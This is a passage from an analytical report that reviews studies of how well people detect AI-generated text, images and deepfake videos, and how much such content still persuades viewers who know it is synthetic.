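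In Cooke and colleagues' study the hit rate was 38.8% and the false-alarm rate 35.4% (100 minus 64.6). People called synthetic items synthetic only 3.4 percentage points more often than they did authentic ones. The standard measure of how well someone separates two kinds of item, regardless of bias, is the sensitivity index:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Despite the similar symbol, d′ is different from the detection rate. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0, and an unbiased viewer with a d′ of 1 is right about 69% of the time. The averages in this study give a d′ of about 0.09.

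Response bias can change the detection rate without any change in this ability. If the same participants had been more suspicious and called 64.6% of the authentic items synthetic, with d′ still at 0.09, they would have caught about 68% of the synthetic items instead of 39%. An evaluator who looked only at the detection rate would think people had become much better at spotting fakes, but overall accuracy would still be about 52%.

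In these experiments, most people lean towards judging content to be real. Stockner and colleagues found higher accuracy for real faces than for synthetic ones, and Somoray and colleagues describe a "truth bias", a tendency to assume that information is true. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis, reports an average accuracy of 55.54% but also an odds ratio of 0.64, which it translates into a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake. The same tendency would explain the difference, since both figures can be right if people miss most fakes but correctly accept most authentic items.

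In Cooke and colleagues' study, accuracy varied modestly with the content and the viewer. Participants were 46.6% accurate on images of human faces and 54.7% accurate on landscapes. Accuracy was slightly higher when the speaker used a language the participant knew, and older participants did worse than younger ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who described themselves as highly familiar with synthetic media (51.9%) and those who described themselves as unfamiliar with it (51.1%).

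### What happens when nobody warns the viewer

Participants in detection experiments know that some items are fake. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice a deepfake without that knowledge. They showed 1,093 people in the UK a minute of an authentic interview with the actor Tom Cruise. One group then watched five authentic clips of him, while a second group watched four of those clips and a deepfake by a visual effects artist. The researchers asked both groups whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary.

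In the group that saw the deepfake, 32.9% said yes, compared with 34.1% in the group that saw only authentic clips. On its own, the first figure would look like a detection rate of about a third. In both groups, the clip people most often found odd was authentic, although the deepfake came second in the group that saw it.

A third group watched the same five clips as the second, but was first warned that at least one was a deepfake. In this group, 21.6% selected the deepfake and nothing else. Another 45% selected more than one clip, and the researchers counted them as wrong even if the deepfake was among their choices. The share who selected the deepfake, alone or with other clips, is therefore somewhere between 21.6% and about 67%. Participants who selected a single clip chose the right one 39.3% of the time, about twice as often as they would have by guessing.

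The test was also strict, since participants had to classify all five clips correctly. A viewer who judges each clip independently and is right 74% of the time would get all five right only about 22% of the time. The warning seems to have helped people find the fake, but 78.4% of those who received it wrongly flagged at least one authentic clip as fake.

Lewis and colleagues used only one deepfake, so their exact figures may not apply to other deepfakes. A much smaller experiment in Ramos's review suggests the same pattern for text. In it, 21 women chatted with a partner who was either a human or an AI. They identified the partner correctly 85% of the time when they knew in advance that it might be an AI, and 52% when they did not.

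Studies can prompt people to look for flaws without directly asking whether a video is fake. Somoray and colleagues found detection rates from 0% to 83.5% in studies that hid their purpose. In the study with the 0% rate, participants summarised what they thought the study was about, and none mentioned manipulated video. In the study with the highest rate, researchers asked for comments on video quality, and participants reported visual flaws in 83.49% of the cruder face swaps and 44.44% of the better ones. People asked to comment on video quality look more closely than people scrolling through a feed, and they can notice a flaw without concluding that the video is fake.

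Laboratory conditions can also make detection harder than it is in daily life. Cooke and colleagues left out captions, comments and source names, and participants could not check claims elsewhere. On a real platform, a user may see a comment pointing out the fake or know that the speaker was in another country that day. Familiarity with the person in a video also improves detection, according to Somoray and colleagues. People are more likely to doubt a video, including an authentic one, if the speaker says something out of character.

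Laboratory scores can therefore overestimate real-world detection, because participants are told to look for AI-generated content, or underestimate it, because the experiment removes context. Which error is larger depends on the case. A short clip from an unknown account offers little context, and few viewers will be looking for signs of AI. A shocking statement attributed to a president will attract journalists who check it and opponents who have a strong incentive to call it fake.

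### How rare fakes change the meaning of a suspicion

Experimenters often make half the items synthetic. If synthetic items are much rarer in a real feed, most of the items people flag as synthetic will be real, even if their hit and false-alarm rates stay the same.

Suppose that 1% of the items in a feed are synthetic, and that a viewer flags as synthetic 60% of the synthetic items and 30% of the authentic ones. Of 10,000 items, 100 are synthetic and 9,900 are authentic. The viewer flags 60 of the synthetic items and 2,970 of the authentic ones, so only about 2% of the 3,030 flagged items are synthetic.

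Lewis and colleagues give the general formula. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and p the share of items that are synthetic, the chance that a flagged item really is synthetic is

pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

In a laboratory test with p at 50%, two-thirds of the same viewer's flags would be right. In the feed, where p is 1%, only 2% would be. For half of her flags in the feed to be right at the same 60% hit rate, she could wrongly flag only about 0.6% of the authentic items. When H equals F, a flag carries no information, because the chance that the flagged item is synthetic stays at p.

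Viewers who rely on suspicion as a defence therefore also miss a substantial share of authentic content. If the viewer in the example ignores everything she flags, she avoids 60% of the synthetic items but also misses 30% of the authentic ones.

The 1% figure is an illustration. The true share varies by platform and topic, and it may be close to 100% among the posts of a single fake account. A viewer's suspicion is much more likely to be correct when the viewer has another reason to distrust the account.

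### Reading speed and fatigue in the JudgeGPT study

For *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth and colleagues collected 2,438 judgments of short news texts from 504 participants on a website called JudgeGPT. Participants correctly identified AI content as AI-generated 58.4% of the time and fake content as fake 68.1% of the time. For AI-written fake news, they judged the origin correctly 58.6% of the time and the veracity 75.1% of the time, and both rates were higher than for truthful AI text.

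Slower judgments were more accurate. Judgments made within the median time of 34 seconds were correct 47.8% of the time on origin and 67.3% on veracity, compared with 56.4% and 74.1% for slower ones. Both origin figures are below the 58.4% for AI content, so the comparison by speed must cover a different set of judgments. The researchers did not assign people to read quickly or slowly, so other differences between careful and hasty readers may contribute to the gap. Still, many people spend much less than 34 seconds on a post in a feed.

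In a study by Loth and colleagues, accuracy in spotting fake news fell over a session, from 71.2% in the first ten judgments to 60.9% in the 21st to 30th. Accuracy in recognising AI-written text stayed at about 56%. They suggest that judging content takes more effort than judging origin, and that operators who flood people with material might exhaust them. They rightly call the finding exploratory. Participants made fewer than five judgments each on average, so if everyone made at least one, no more than 96 of the 504 can have reached a 21st, and probably fewer did. The late figures therefore come from a small group who may have been worse at the task from the start. Researchers would have to follow the same people through the whole session to separate fatigue from dropout.

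In another example of response bias from the study, participants who were more familiar with fake news tended to rate texts as more machine-like but were hardly more accurate (the correlations were below 0.12). *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), an earlier analysis of 154 JudgeGPT participants, had found a correlation of 0.35 between familiarity and accuracy in judging origin, and took this as a sign that experience with fake news might improve detection. The larger sample gives little support to that idea. Lewis and colleagues saw a similar pattern with video. People who already knew about deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but they did not do so significantly more often when a deepfake was present.

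All seven models in the JudgeGPT study are old by the standards of late 2026. Three came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o), and the other four were small models from Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The results do not show how well people would detect content from current models.

### The few people who detect AI text reliably

Some readers detect AI-generated text far better than average. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired freelancers to read 300 English nonfiction articles, half by human journalists and half by AI. Each AI article shared its title and subtitle with a human one. Four readers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones as AI. They still rated their confidence at 4.03 out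 of 5 on average.

Five readers who often used language models for writing or editing caught 92.7% of the AI-generated articles in the same test and flagged only about 4% of the human articles. Their d′ was above 3, compared with about 0.1 for the inexperienced readers. Across all five experiments, their majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. They received no training from the researchers and no feedback on their mistakes.

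The five readers' performance is unlikely to be luck. Russell and colleagues found the first of them among their initial readers, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, who did about as well. The group kept up its performance on new articles by other models, including OpenAI's o1-pro, which came out during the study and was new to all five. Paraphrasing the AI articles, or having the model make them sound more human, did not defeat the group's majority vote either.

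Individually, the experts were less dependable. One caught only 16.7% of the o1-pro articles and none of the versions that the model had made to sound more human. This reader relied too much on informal language as a sign of a human author. Another had trouble with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that experiment as AI-generated. This reader depended heavily on a list of words that AI overuses, but did not know which words were common in Claude's writing.

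The experts' most common clues were words such as "crucial" and "vibrant", followed by formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. Inexperienced readers wrongly treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected human writers to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI, but humans make more.

People who know a subject well can still fail to recognise AI-written text about it. In the studies Ramos reviewed, spine surgeons could not distinguish AI-written application statements from human ones, and reviewers of surgical manuscripts identified the author correctly only 54% of the time. Exceptions included two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme, who were right 97% and 99% of the time. With so few raters, it is hard to say what made them different.

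These experts are more useful for exposing an operation than for protecting its audience. Russell and colleagues paid their readers $2 per article, so a panel of five costs about $10 per article. A platform or newspaper could afford that for a suspicious website but not for every post. Even a few such readers in an audience make a report likely, provided they are looking for AI-generated text. But the articles in the study ran to several hundred words, and nobody knows whether the same readers would do as well with a two-sentence social media reply, which contains far fewer clues.

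Even this panel could often be wrong about the articles it flags if AI-generated articles are rare. It raised no false alarms on 150 human-written articles, but that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%. At that rate, if only 1% of articles were AI-generated, only about a third of the articles it flagged would be. Investigators avoid much of this problem by starting with accounts or sites they already have reason to suspect.

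### Training, groups and machines

Training and other aids improve detection, but not by much on average. *As good as chance* reports 65.14% accuracy in experiments that used aids such as feedback, AI support or exaggerated visual flaws. Stockner and colleagues put accuracy at 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve the detection of synthetic faces. Somoray and colleagues found mixed results. Training people to look for particular flaws may also become less useful once developers fix those flaws.

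Combining several people's judgments improves detection. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) tested 200 people and 95 automatic detectors on two sets of 1,000 videos. One set came from an existing benchmark. For the other, volunteers filmed themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee, and the researchers used publicly available tools to swap the faces. Individuals were right 74.3% of the time on the benchmark and 78.4% on the home videos, well above the averages in the meta-analyses. The detectors averaged 61.0% on the benchmark and 53.7% on the home videos.

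When the researchers combined the ratings of everyone who had seen a video, giving more weight to people who were accurate on other videos, accuracy rose to 89.0% on one set of videos and 92.8% on the home videos. Adding detectors to these groups raised accuracy on the first set to 94.1%. On the home videos, accuracy with detectors was no better, at 92.4%, but the remaining highly confident mistakes were eliminated. People mostly erred by accepting fakes and detectors by rejecting authentic videos, so each could correct the other.

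A crowd's combined judgment can therefore be more accurate than that of almost any of its members. But in an ordinary feed, nobody collects viewers' judgments or knows who has been accurate before. The 89% and 93% figures describe what a platform could achieve with an organised panel. Someone viewing alone would still perform at the level measured for individuals, or probably below it without a warning.

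### Operators choose what they publish

A typical detection test measures how well people detect a model's average output, but an operator can generate several drafts and publish only the best one, which can be much harder to detect.

Suppose that half of a model's images are poor, so that 80% of viewers recognise them as synthetic, and half are good, so that only 40% do. A test on a random sample would find a detection rate of 60%. An operator who generates four images and publishes the best has a 94% chance of getting at least one good image (1 − 0.5⁴), which lowers the expected detection rate to 42.5%. If an image has no effect on viewers who recognise it as synthetic, this selection raises the share of the effect that survives from 40% to 57.5% without any change to the model.

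The example assumes that the operator can tell a good image from a poor one. This is easier because the operator knows that the image is synthetic and has time to look for flaws. But an operator writing in a foreign language may be a worse judge than the audience, and may miss an odd idiom that a native speaker would notice. Selection also takes work, so it suits a campaign built around one forged recording better than a network that publishes thousands of automatic replies, whose posts will be closer to the average quality of generated content.

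Researchers also select the items they test, though not always as an operator would. Lewis and colleagues used a polished, professionally made deepfake, which was close to the best an operator could have obtained at the time. Cooke and colleagues wanted items of average quality for online content. When they took synthetic items from existing content, they checked for visible or audible flaws to confirm that the items were synthetic. This guarded against mislabelling, but it excluded fakes without noticeable flaws, the kind an operator would most like to publish. Even so, participants recognised only 38.8% of the synthetic items.

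An evaluator who wants to know how well a model would serve a careful operator should have someone pick the best of several drafts before the test, and should report how much detection varies between items as well as the average. In an unattended network of accounts, one absurd post can give an account away, so it is more useful to measure how often the model produces something that almost any viewer would recognise as AI-generated.

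## Whether content still persuades people who know it is synthetic

How much detection protects an audience depends on the retained effect, r. Measuring it takes three groups: people who see the content and know it is synthetic, people who see it and take it for genuine, and people who never see it. If K, U and C are their average answers to the same question, then

r = (K − C) / (U − C).

Many experiments on AI labels have no group that never saw the content, so they can show that a label lowered belief but not how much of the content's effect remained. Suppose a fake video accuses a mayor of theft, and people rate her guilt from 0 to 10. Viewers who think the video is real give an average rating of 8, and viewers who know it is fake give an average of 5. If people who never saw the video average 2, it raised the rating by 6 points among viewers who believed it and by 3 among those who knew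 it was fake, so half the effect remained. If people who never saw it average 5, none of the effect remained among viewers who knew it was fake.

Where researchers have published enough to estimate r, the estimates are close to 1 for policy arguments and roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for faked confessions, with wide margins of error.

### Arguments written by AI

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, gives the clearest estimate for written arguments. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one message in favour of each of four policies, on geoengineering, drug imports, salaries for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms, and the researchers corrected factual errors by hand. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read one message and rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers told a third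 of them that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, told another third that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

Support rose by 9.74 points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 92.0% believed it. The rise was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label, which was not a significant difference (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).

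The group with the human label is a better baseline for calculating r than the unlabelled group, because it better represents readers who have been fooled. In the unlabelled group, 31% already thought that AI had written the message. Support rose 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human label, or 1.82 points less when the analysis left out people who did not believe their label. Neither difference was statistically significant. The published figures imply a rise of about 10.5 points under the human label, so r is about 1 − 1.82/10.5, or 0.83. The confidence interval for the 1.82-point difference, −3.74 to 0.10, gives r values from about 0.64 to 1.01. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no loss of persuasive effect to a loss of about a third.

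Gallegos and colleagues chose conditions that favoured persuasion. The policies were little discussed and not very polarised, so few participants had firm views to defend. The messages were factual, and the label called the AI an expert. Few readers of a covert operation's posts would assume that an expert wrote them. The researchers suspect that labels have especially little effect on logical, evidence-based messages and might do more to weaken a more personal appeal. Older participants also responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

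Conversation gives a similar result. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a label identifying the chatbot as AI. In the labelled group, 97.8% correctly recalled the label, so inattention cannot explain why it made so little difference. The researchers' statistical model estimated the difference at 0.06 points (90% confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08), which makes r about 1.00 (range 0.84 to 1.17). A value above 1 would mean that the label made the chatbot more persuasive. However, people who chat with a bot may well assume that it is one, in which case the unlabelled group also knew they were talking to AI.

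The same paper found that disclosing persuasive intent does reduce persuasion. The plain AI label had not made participants noticeably more aware that someone was trying to persuade them. Human-detectability tests measure whether people can tell that AI made something, but in this experiment knowing that made no difference to persuasion.

Some studies of text have found that a label weakens the message. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports Ji and Zhang's finding that an "AI-written" label made texts correcting health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss. It also describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, and fell further when they thought they were talking to a human. Both results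 imply an r below 1.

A meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, covering 121 randomised experiments and 53,977 participants, supports the view that the loss of persuasiveness is usually small. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that the meta-analysis found no difference between AI and human communicators in their influence on perceptions, attitudes or actual behaviour, but that AI was less effective at changing intentions. These results are averaged across uses as different as newscasts and live chats, so they are a poor guide to any one kind of operation.

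### Headlines and images with labels

Labels seem to matter more for headlines, where the reader has a report to trust and little or no argument to weigh. Altay and Gilardi found that labelling news headlines as AI-generated made people rate them as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false. According to Wittenberg and colleagues' summary, readers assumed that AI had made up the entire story. Such a label could hurt a site like DC Weekly, which used rewritten real news to build a reputation, because it would also reduce trust in the accurate stories. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also reports lower perceived accuracy, but only limited effects beyond that.

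Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in which each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-generated and misleading. The first experiment used 14 such posts and the second used 29. After an unrelated, distracting task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

In the first experiment, labeling the image only as AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, which would move an average viewer to about the 44th percentile of people who saw the post without a label. Labeling it "manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations. In the second experiment, a label describing the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Belief fell most when the label also included information about the truth of the claim.

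Nobody in these experiments rated the claims without seeing a post, so r cannot be calculated. The small reductions also do not prove that r is high, because the label was an unobtrusive banner under the image and some participants wrote that they had missed it at first. People who read and believed the label probably changed their minds more than the average participant did.

Labels can also shift belief in unlabelled content. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with generated images. The labels also made the same participants more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. An operator who puts a false caption on an authentic photograph could benefit, since viewers may take the missing label as a sign that the post is reliable.

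### Faked confessions and accusations

Detection ought to matter most when a recording serves as proof. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested such a case in three preregistered experiments. In the first two, participants watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed secretly in a bar, in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admits to taking a bribe. The researchers had replaced the actor's face with another man's. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime on a scale from −3 (definitely not) through 0 ("impossible to say") to 3 (definitely yes).

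The first experiment had 175 American participants. Those who received the warning gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. Of the 75 people warned, 52 said they thought the video was a deepfake, and their average was also 0.87. Of these 52, 53.8% judged Carter guilty and explained their answer by citing what he said in the video, compared with 12.0% of the control group. Warned participants also considered Carter less suitable for public office than the control group did.

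The second experiment, with 275 participants, added a group that saw the deepfake without any warning, which makes it possible to calculate r. The unwarned group's average guilt rating was 2.14, and the control group's was −0.29. The researchers gave 74 people either the specific warning or a generic reminder that deepfakes exist, and 47 of them concluded that the video was fake. Their average was 0.43. The retained effect is therefore

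r = (0.43 + 0.29) / (2.14 + 0.29) = 0.72 / 2.43 ≈ 0.30.

Because there were so few participants, r could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.57, counting only the uncertainty in the numerator. The first experiment used the same deepfake but had no unwarned group. Using the unwarned average from the second experiment gives an r of 0.50, with a range of about 0.32 to 0.68. The estimate also depends on the measure used. In the second experiment, 86.5% of unwarned viewers judged Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 44.7% of those who knew it was fake and 10.4% of the control group. Calculated from these shares, r is 0.45 instead of 0.30.

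In the third experiment, 223 people in Britain watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. The deepfake version was made with generative AI software, not a face swap. Thirty of the 50 people warned about the deepfake believed it was fake, and they rated her guilt at 0.67 on average. People who watched a real recording of the same script without a warning averaged 2.00. The experiment had no control group, but if people given no information had answered "impossible to say", r would be about 0.33.

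The fictional setting may have raised these figures. Participants knew nothing else about Carter, and some may have judged him as they would a film character, calling him guilty without believing that a crime took place. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, although participants' written explanations showed no confusion about what was fictional. In a real scandal, the official would deny the bribe, journalists would investigate, and many people would already have an opinion of him.

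*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a podcast interview in which a witness names a local politician as the driver, while a control group read only the briefing. Some viewers were warned that the video had been flagged as a deepfake "and therefore the content is likely to be false". Every group that saw the video, warned or not, rated the politician as guiltier than the control group did.

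In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the unflattering introduction cut the video's effect by about half compared with the version that had neither. The published test statistics imply that the warning alone left about two thirds of the effect when the witness seemed respectable. That figure includes people who did not believe the warning, so r is probably lower among those who did.

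Psychologists call this pattern the continued influence effect, in which information keeps shaping people's judgments after they learn it is false. One explanation is that people build a mental model of what happened, and a correction leaves a gap in it. In the hit-and-run case, the model includes a victim, a white car and a road, and the driver comes from the deepfake. If people are warned that the video is fake but aren't given another suspect, they may keep blaming the only one they have. This suggests that fact-checkers should do better when they can say what really happened as well as that the video is fake.

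Spearing and colleagues found their result somewhat surprising, because corrections often eliminate the effect of false accusations on people's impressions of the accused. They point out that such studies usually list several vague misdeeds, while theirs concerned one concrete event, which leaves a more noticeable gap when corrected.

### Doubted videos that still hurt a politician

Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues tested deepfakes of real politicians, about whom viewers know a good deal, in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). According to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands answered three surveys over about a week in 2021 and watched either a genuine political address or a deepfake.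 In the American deepfake, the Democrat Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma gave an anti-immigrant speech.

Participants found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine addresses, yet their opinions of both politicians fell. The drop was largest among people who had supported the politician. Views on the issues did not change. For example, Americans who saw the Pelosi video did not view the riot more favorably. Most of the drop in opinion had faded by the end of the week.

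Averages like these cannot establish that people who recognised the videos as fake lowered their opinion of the politician. The minority who believed the videos could have caused the whole drop, even if everyone else ignored them. But another result Petrova reports makes this less likely. Participants who read a point-by-point fact-check straight after the video believed it even less, yet the fact-check did not restore the politician's reputation. If belief had caused the damage, reducing belief should have repaired at least some of it.

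*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) reports an earlier experiment that tested deepfakes of a prominent Democrat on 1,187 people in the same two countries. Participants found the deepfake with plausible content much more credible than those with implausible content, but the implausible ones damaged the politician's standing more.

This does not mean that being unconvincing helped. An outrageous statement is harder to believe but more damaging if believed, so the same wording raises both the detection rate, d, and the effect on each person who is fooled. Suppose a plausible fake has an effect of 1 on each viewer who believes it, and 30% of viewers recognise it as fake. An outrageous fake has an effect of 2, and 60% recognise it. If both fakes keep 30% of their effect on viewers who recognise them (r = 0.3), the average effect per viewer is 1 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.79 for the plausible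 fake and 2 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 1.16 for the outrageous one. A detection test would wrongly rank the plausible fake as the greater risk.

Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, compared a deepfake with simpler methods of deception. Each of 802 Austrians saw one of four versions of a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One version paired an accurate caption with an authentic clip of her speaking about Christian values. The other three had a false caption claiming she had openly admitted that only Christian refugees from Ukraine were welcome. This caption appeared with the same authentic clip, with a crude edit that added audio from another interview, or with a deepfake in which a voice imitator spoke words she never said.

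| Version of the post | Belief that she favours Christian refugees (1–7) | Rating of her integrity (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic clip, accurate caption | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Authentic clip, false caption | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Crude edit, false caption | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake, false caption | 4.01 | 3.54 |

The deepfake was the least credible of the four, about a point below the authentic video on a seven-point scale. Both the deepfake and the crude edit still raised belief in the false claim compared with the authentic post, and only the deepfake significantly lowered ratings of von der Leyen's integrity. An exploratory analysis found no significant sign that the fakes influenced belief by seeming credible.

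The caption may explain much of the effect on belief. It stated the false claim in all three misleading versions, so even viewers who spotted the fake video had read the claim. Participants who saw the deepfake believed the claim only 0.14 points more than those who saw the authentic clip with the same caption, a non-significant difference. The effect was also modest. An average of 4.01 is almost exactly the middle of the scale, so these participants were more undecided than convinced, and the posts did not affect their belief in three other false statements about the EU and refugees.

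One result points towards a low r. In the main experiment of *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), with 443 participants, homemade deepfakes planted false memories of invented political scandals and in some cases lowered people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than the same misinformation in plain text. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories after they had explained the deception to participants. A researcher who explains exactly what was invented, and why, is more convincing than a one-line warning from an unnamed source. The follow-up therefore suggests that a thorough correction can bring r close to zero, even though a label usually does not.

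### Why arguments survive and recordings mostly don't

A reader can judge an argument without knowing who made it. Whether imported drugs would be cheaper, for example, does not depend on whether a machine wrote the message saying so. A reader who learns that the author was an AI and keeps her new opinion has not necessarily made a mistake. Clark and Lewandowsky cite findings that warnings did not significantly reduce either the persuasiveness of political messages tailored to the recipient or people's willingness to follow a language model's moral advice.

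A recording is evidence for a claim only because the event in front of the camera caused the recording. Once viewers know that Carter never spoke the words, the video is no evidence of whether he took a bribe, and they should answer as the control group did. r should therefore be 0, and any higher value means the video still influences them. With faked confessions, viewers came much closer to 0 than an r of 0.83 or 1.00 would suggest, but they did not reach it.

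A news report lies between the two. Readers usually cannot check it, so they rely on the source, and a label that casts doubt on the source removes some of their reason to believe the report. This fits the lower accuracy ratings that readers give labelled headlines.

Damage to a reputation needs a different explanation, because the fact-checks of the Pelosi and Buma videos changed what people believed but not how they felt. Petrova describes this as a disconnect between judging whether a video is authentic and being affected by it emotionally. Seeing a politician appear to say something repellent may leave an unpleasant association that a correction does not remove. This is plausible but not established, because participants rated the politicians but nobody measured such associations directly. The control group also watched a genuine address, which may have improved their opinions of the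 politician and so widened the gap between the groups.

None of these experiments tests crowds of invented citizens, whose apparent agreement should count for little once readers know that a machine wrote the posts. The nearest evidence is about trust in the sender. *Unspectacular Feed* summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Readers would presumably lose more trust in an invented friend or journalist who turned out to be a machine, because they would also discover a lie about who was speaking.

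### Being told and noticing

Most estimates of r come from people who read a label, while detectability tests measure whether people notice a fake unaided. Someone who notices an odd shadow may only half believe that an image is fake, and that doubt may reduce its influence less than a clear warning would. Spearing and colleagues studied participants who saw their deepfake without a warning. When the witness had a British accent, participants who more strongly suspected a fake gave somewhat lower guilt ratings (correlation −0.24), and suspicion accounted for about 6% of the variation in those ratings. When the same witness had an Indian accent, the correlation was −0.10 and not statistically significant.

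Noticing that content is synthetic may also reduce persuasion more than a label does. The label on the policy messages described an expert AI and did not suggest deception. A reader who discovers that a supposed neighbour's post came from a language model learns that somebody has lied to her, and may start to wonder why. If awareness of persuasive intent is what reduces persuasion, as the chatbot experiment suggests, the r for people who uncover a covert operation could be well below 0.83. To test this, researchers would have to use synthetic content that is attributed to a person but contains clues to its real origin.

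People who recognise a fake also differ from people who do not. In the second confession experiment, the estimate of 0.30 compares viewers who decided the video was fake with everyone who had received no warning. If the first group were more cautious and would have hesitated to call Carter guilty anyway, the comparison exaggerates the effect of recognising the fake, and the true r is higher.

One way around this is to compare only the randomly assigned groups. Among everyone who read the specific warning, the deepfake kept 37% of its effect on average, and 82% thought the video was fake. In the model, setting the surviving share, 1 − d(1 − r), to 0.37 and d to 0.82 gives an r of about 0.24. But this assumes that the video fooled every unwarned viewer, and the unwarned group's average answer on whether it was a deepfake was close to "impossible to say". If 40% of them had recognised it without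 help, r would fall to about 0.07.

The true value of r is probably higher than 0.07 or 0.24, because both figures also assume that a warning works only by making people recognise the fake. In the same experiment, a generic warning that deepfakes exist did not make participants any more likely to think that the video was a deepfake, yet it lowered their average guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.73. Some of the specific warning's effect probably also came from reminding people that deepfakes exist, rather than from making them recognise this one.

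The warnings also weakened real evidence. When participants watched the authentic recording of the confession, the generic warning reduced the recording's effect by about 28%, and a false warning that it was a deepfake reduced the effect by about 36%. A politician caught on camera could exploit this by calling the video a fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

Nearly all these outcomes are survey answers given minutes after a single exposure. The exception is Pelosi and Buma's three-wave study, in which most of the measured effect was gone within days. Such a short effect may be enough for an operator who publishes a fake the day before a vote, but one who wants to damage a reputation gradually over years would gain little from it unless something renewed it.

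### The estimates in the model

The table applies the rough estimates of r to detection rates of 39% and 90%. Participants in Cooke and colleagues' study recognised 39% of synthetic items in a setting that resembled a social media feed. Experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study recognised close to 90% of AI-written articles. The ranges in brackets reflect sampling error only.

| Content | Study | Retained effect r | Surviving effect at d = 0.39 | Surviving effect at d = 0.9 |
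|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about a policy | *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | 1.00 (0.84–1.17) | 100% | 100% |
| Written policy argument | Gallegos and colleagues | 0.83 (0.64–1.01) | 93% | 85% |
| Accusation by a respectable witness | Spearing and colleagues, second experiment | 0.67 or lower | 87% or less | 70% or less |
| Confession to a bribe | Clark and Lewandowsky, first experiment | 0.50 (0.32–0.68) | 81% | 55% |
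| Confession to a bribe | Clark and Lewandowsky, second experiment | 0.30 (0.02–0.57) | 73% | 37% |
| Confession to eating meat | Clark and Lewandowsky, third experiment | 0.33 (assumed baseline) | 74% | 40% |

Raising the detection rate from 39% to 90% removes only eight percentage points of the written policy arguments' effect. An evaluator who found that readers could easily spot a model's policy essays would therefore learn almost nothing about how well those essays persuade. The same increase removes 36 points of the confession's effect in the second experiment, so a detection test is informative about forged recordings. However, a forged recording that nine in ten viewers recognise as fake still has more than a third of its effect.

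That last figure is much less certain than it looks. If 90% of viewers recognise a confession as fake, it keeps 12% of its effect at the bottom of the range for r, 0.02, and 61% at the top, 0.57. To make up the loss by reaching more people, an operator would need about eight times the audience in the first case and less than twice in the second. The estimate rests on 47 people who watched an invented official and knew he was fake. Evaluators would learn more about the risk of forged recordings from a larger experiment with real public figures, and with a group that never sees the video, than from another measurement of how often people can spot forgeries.

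## What repeated exposure does

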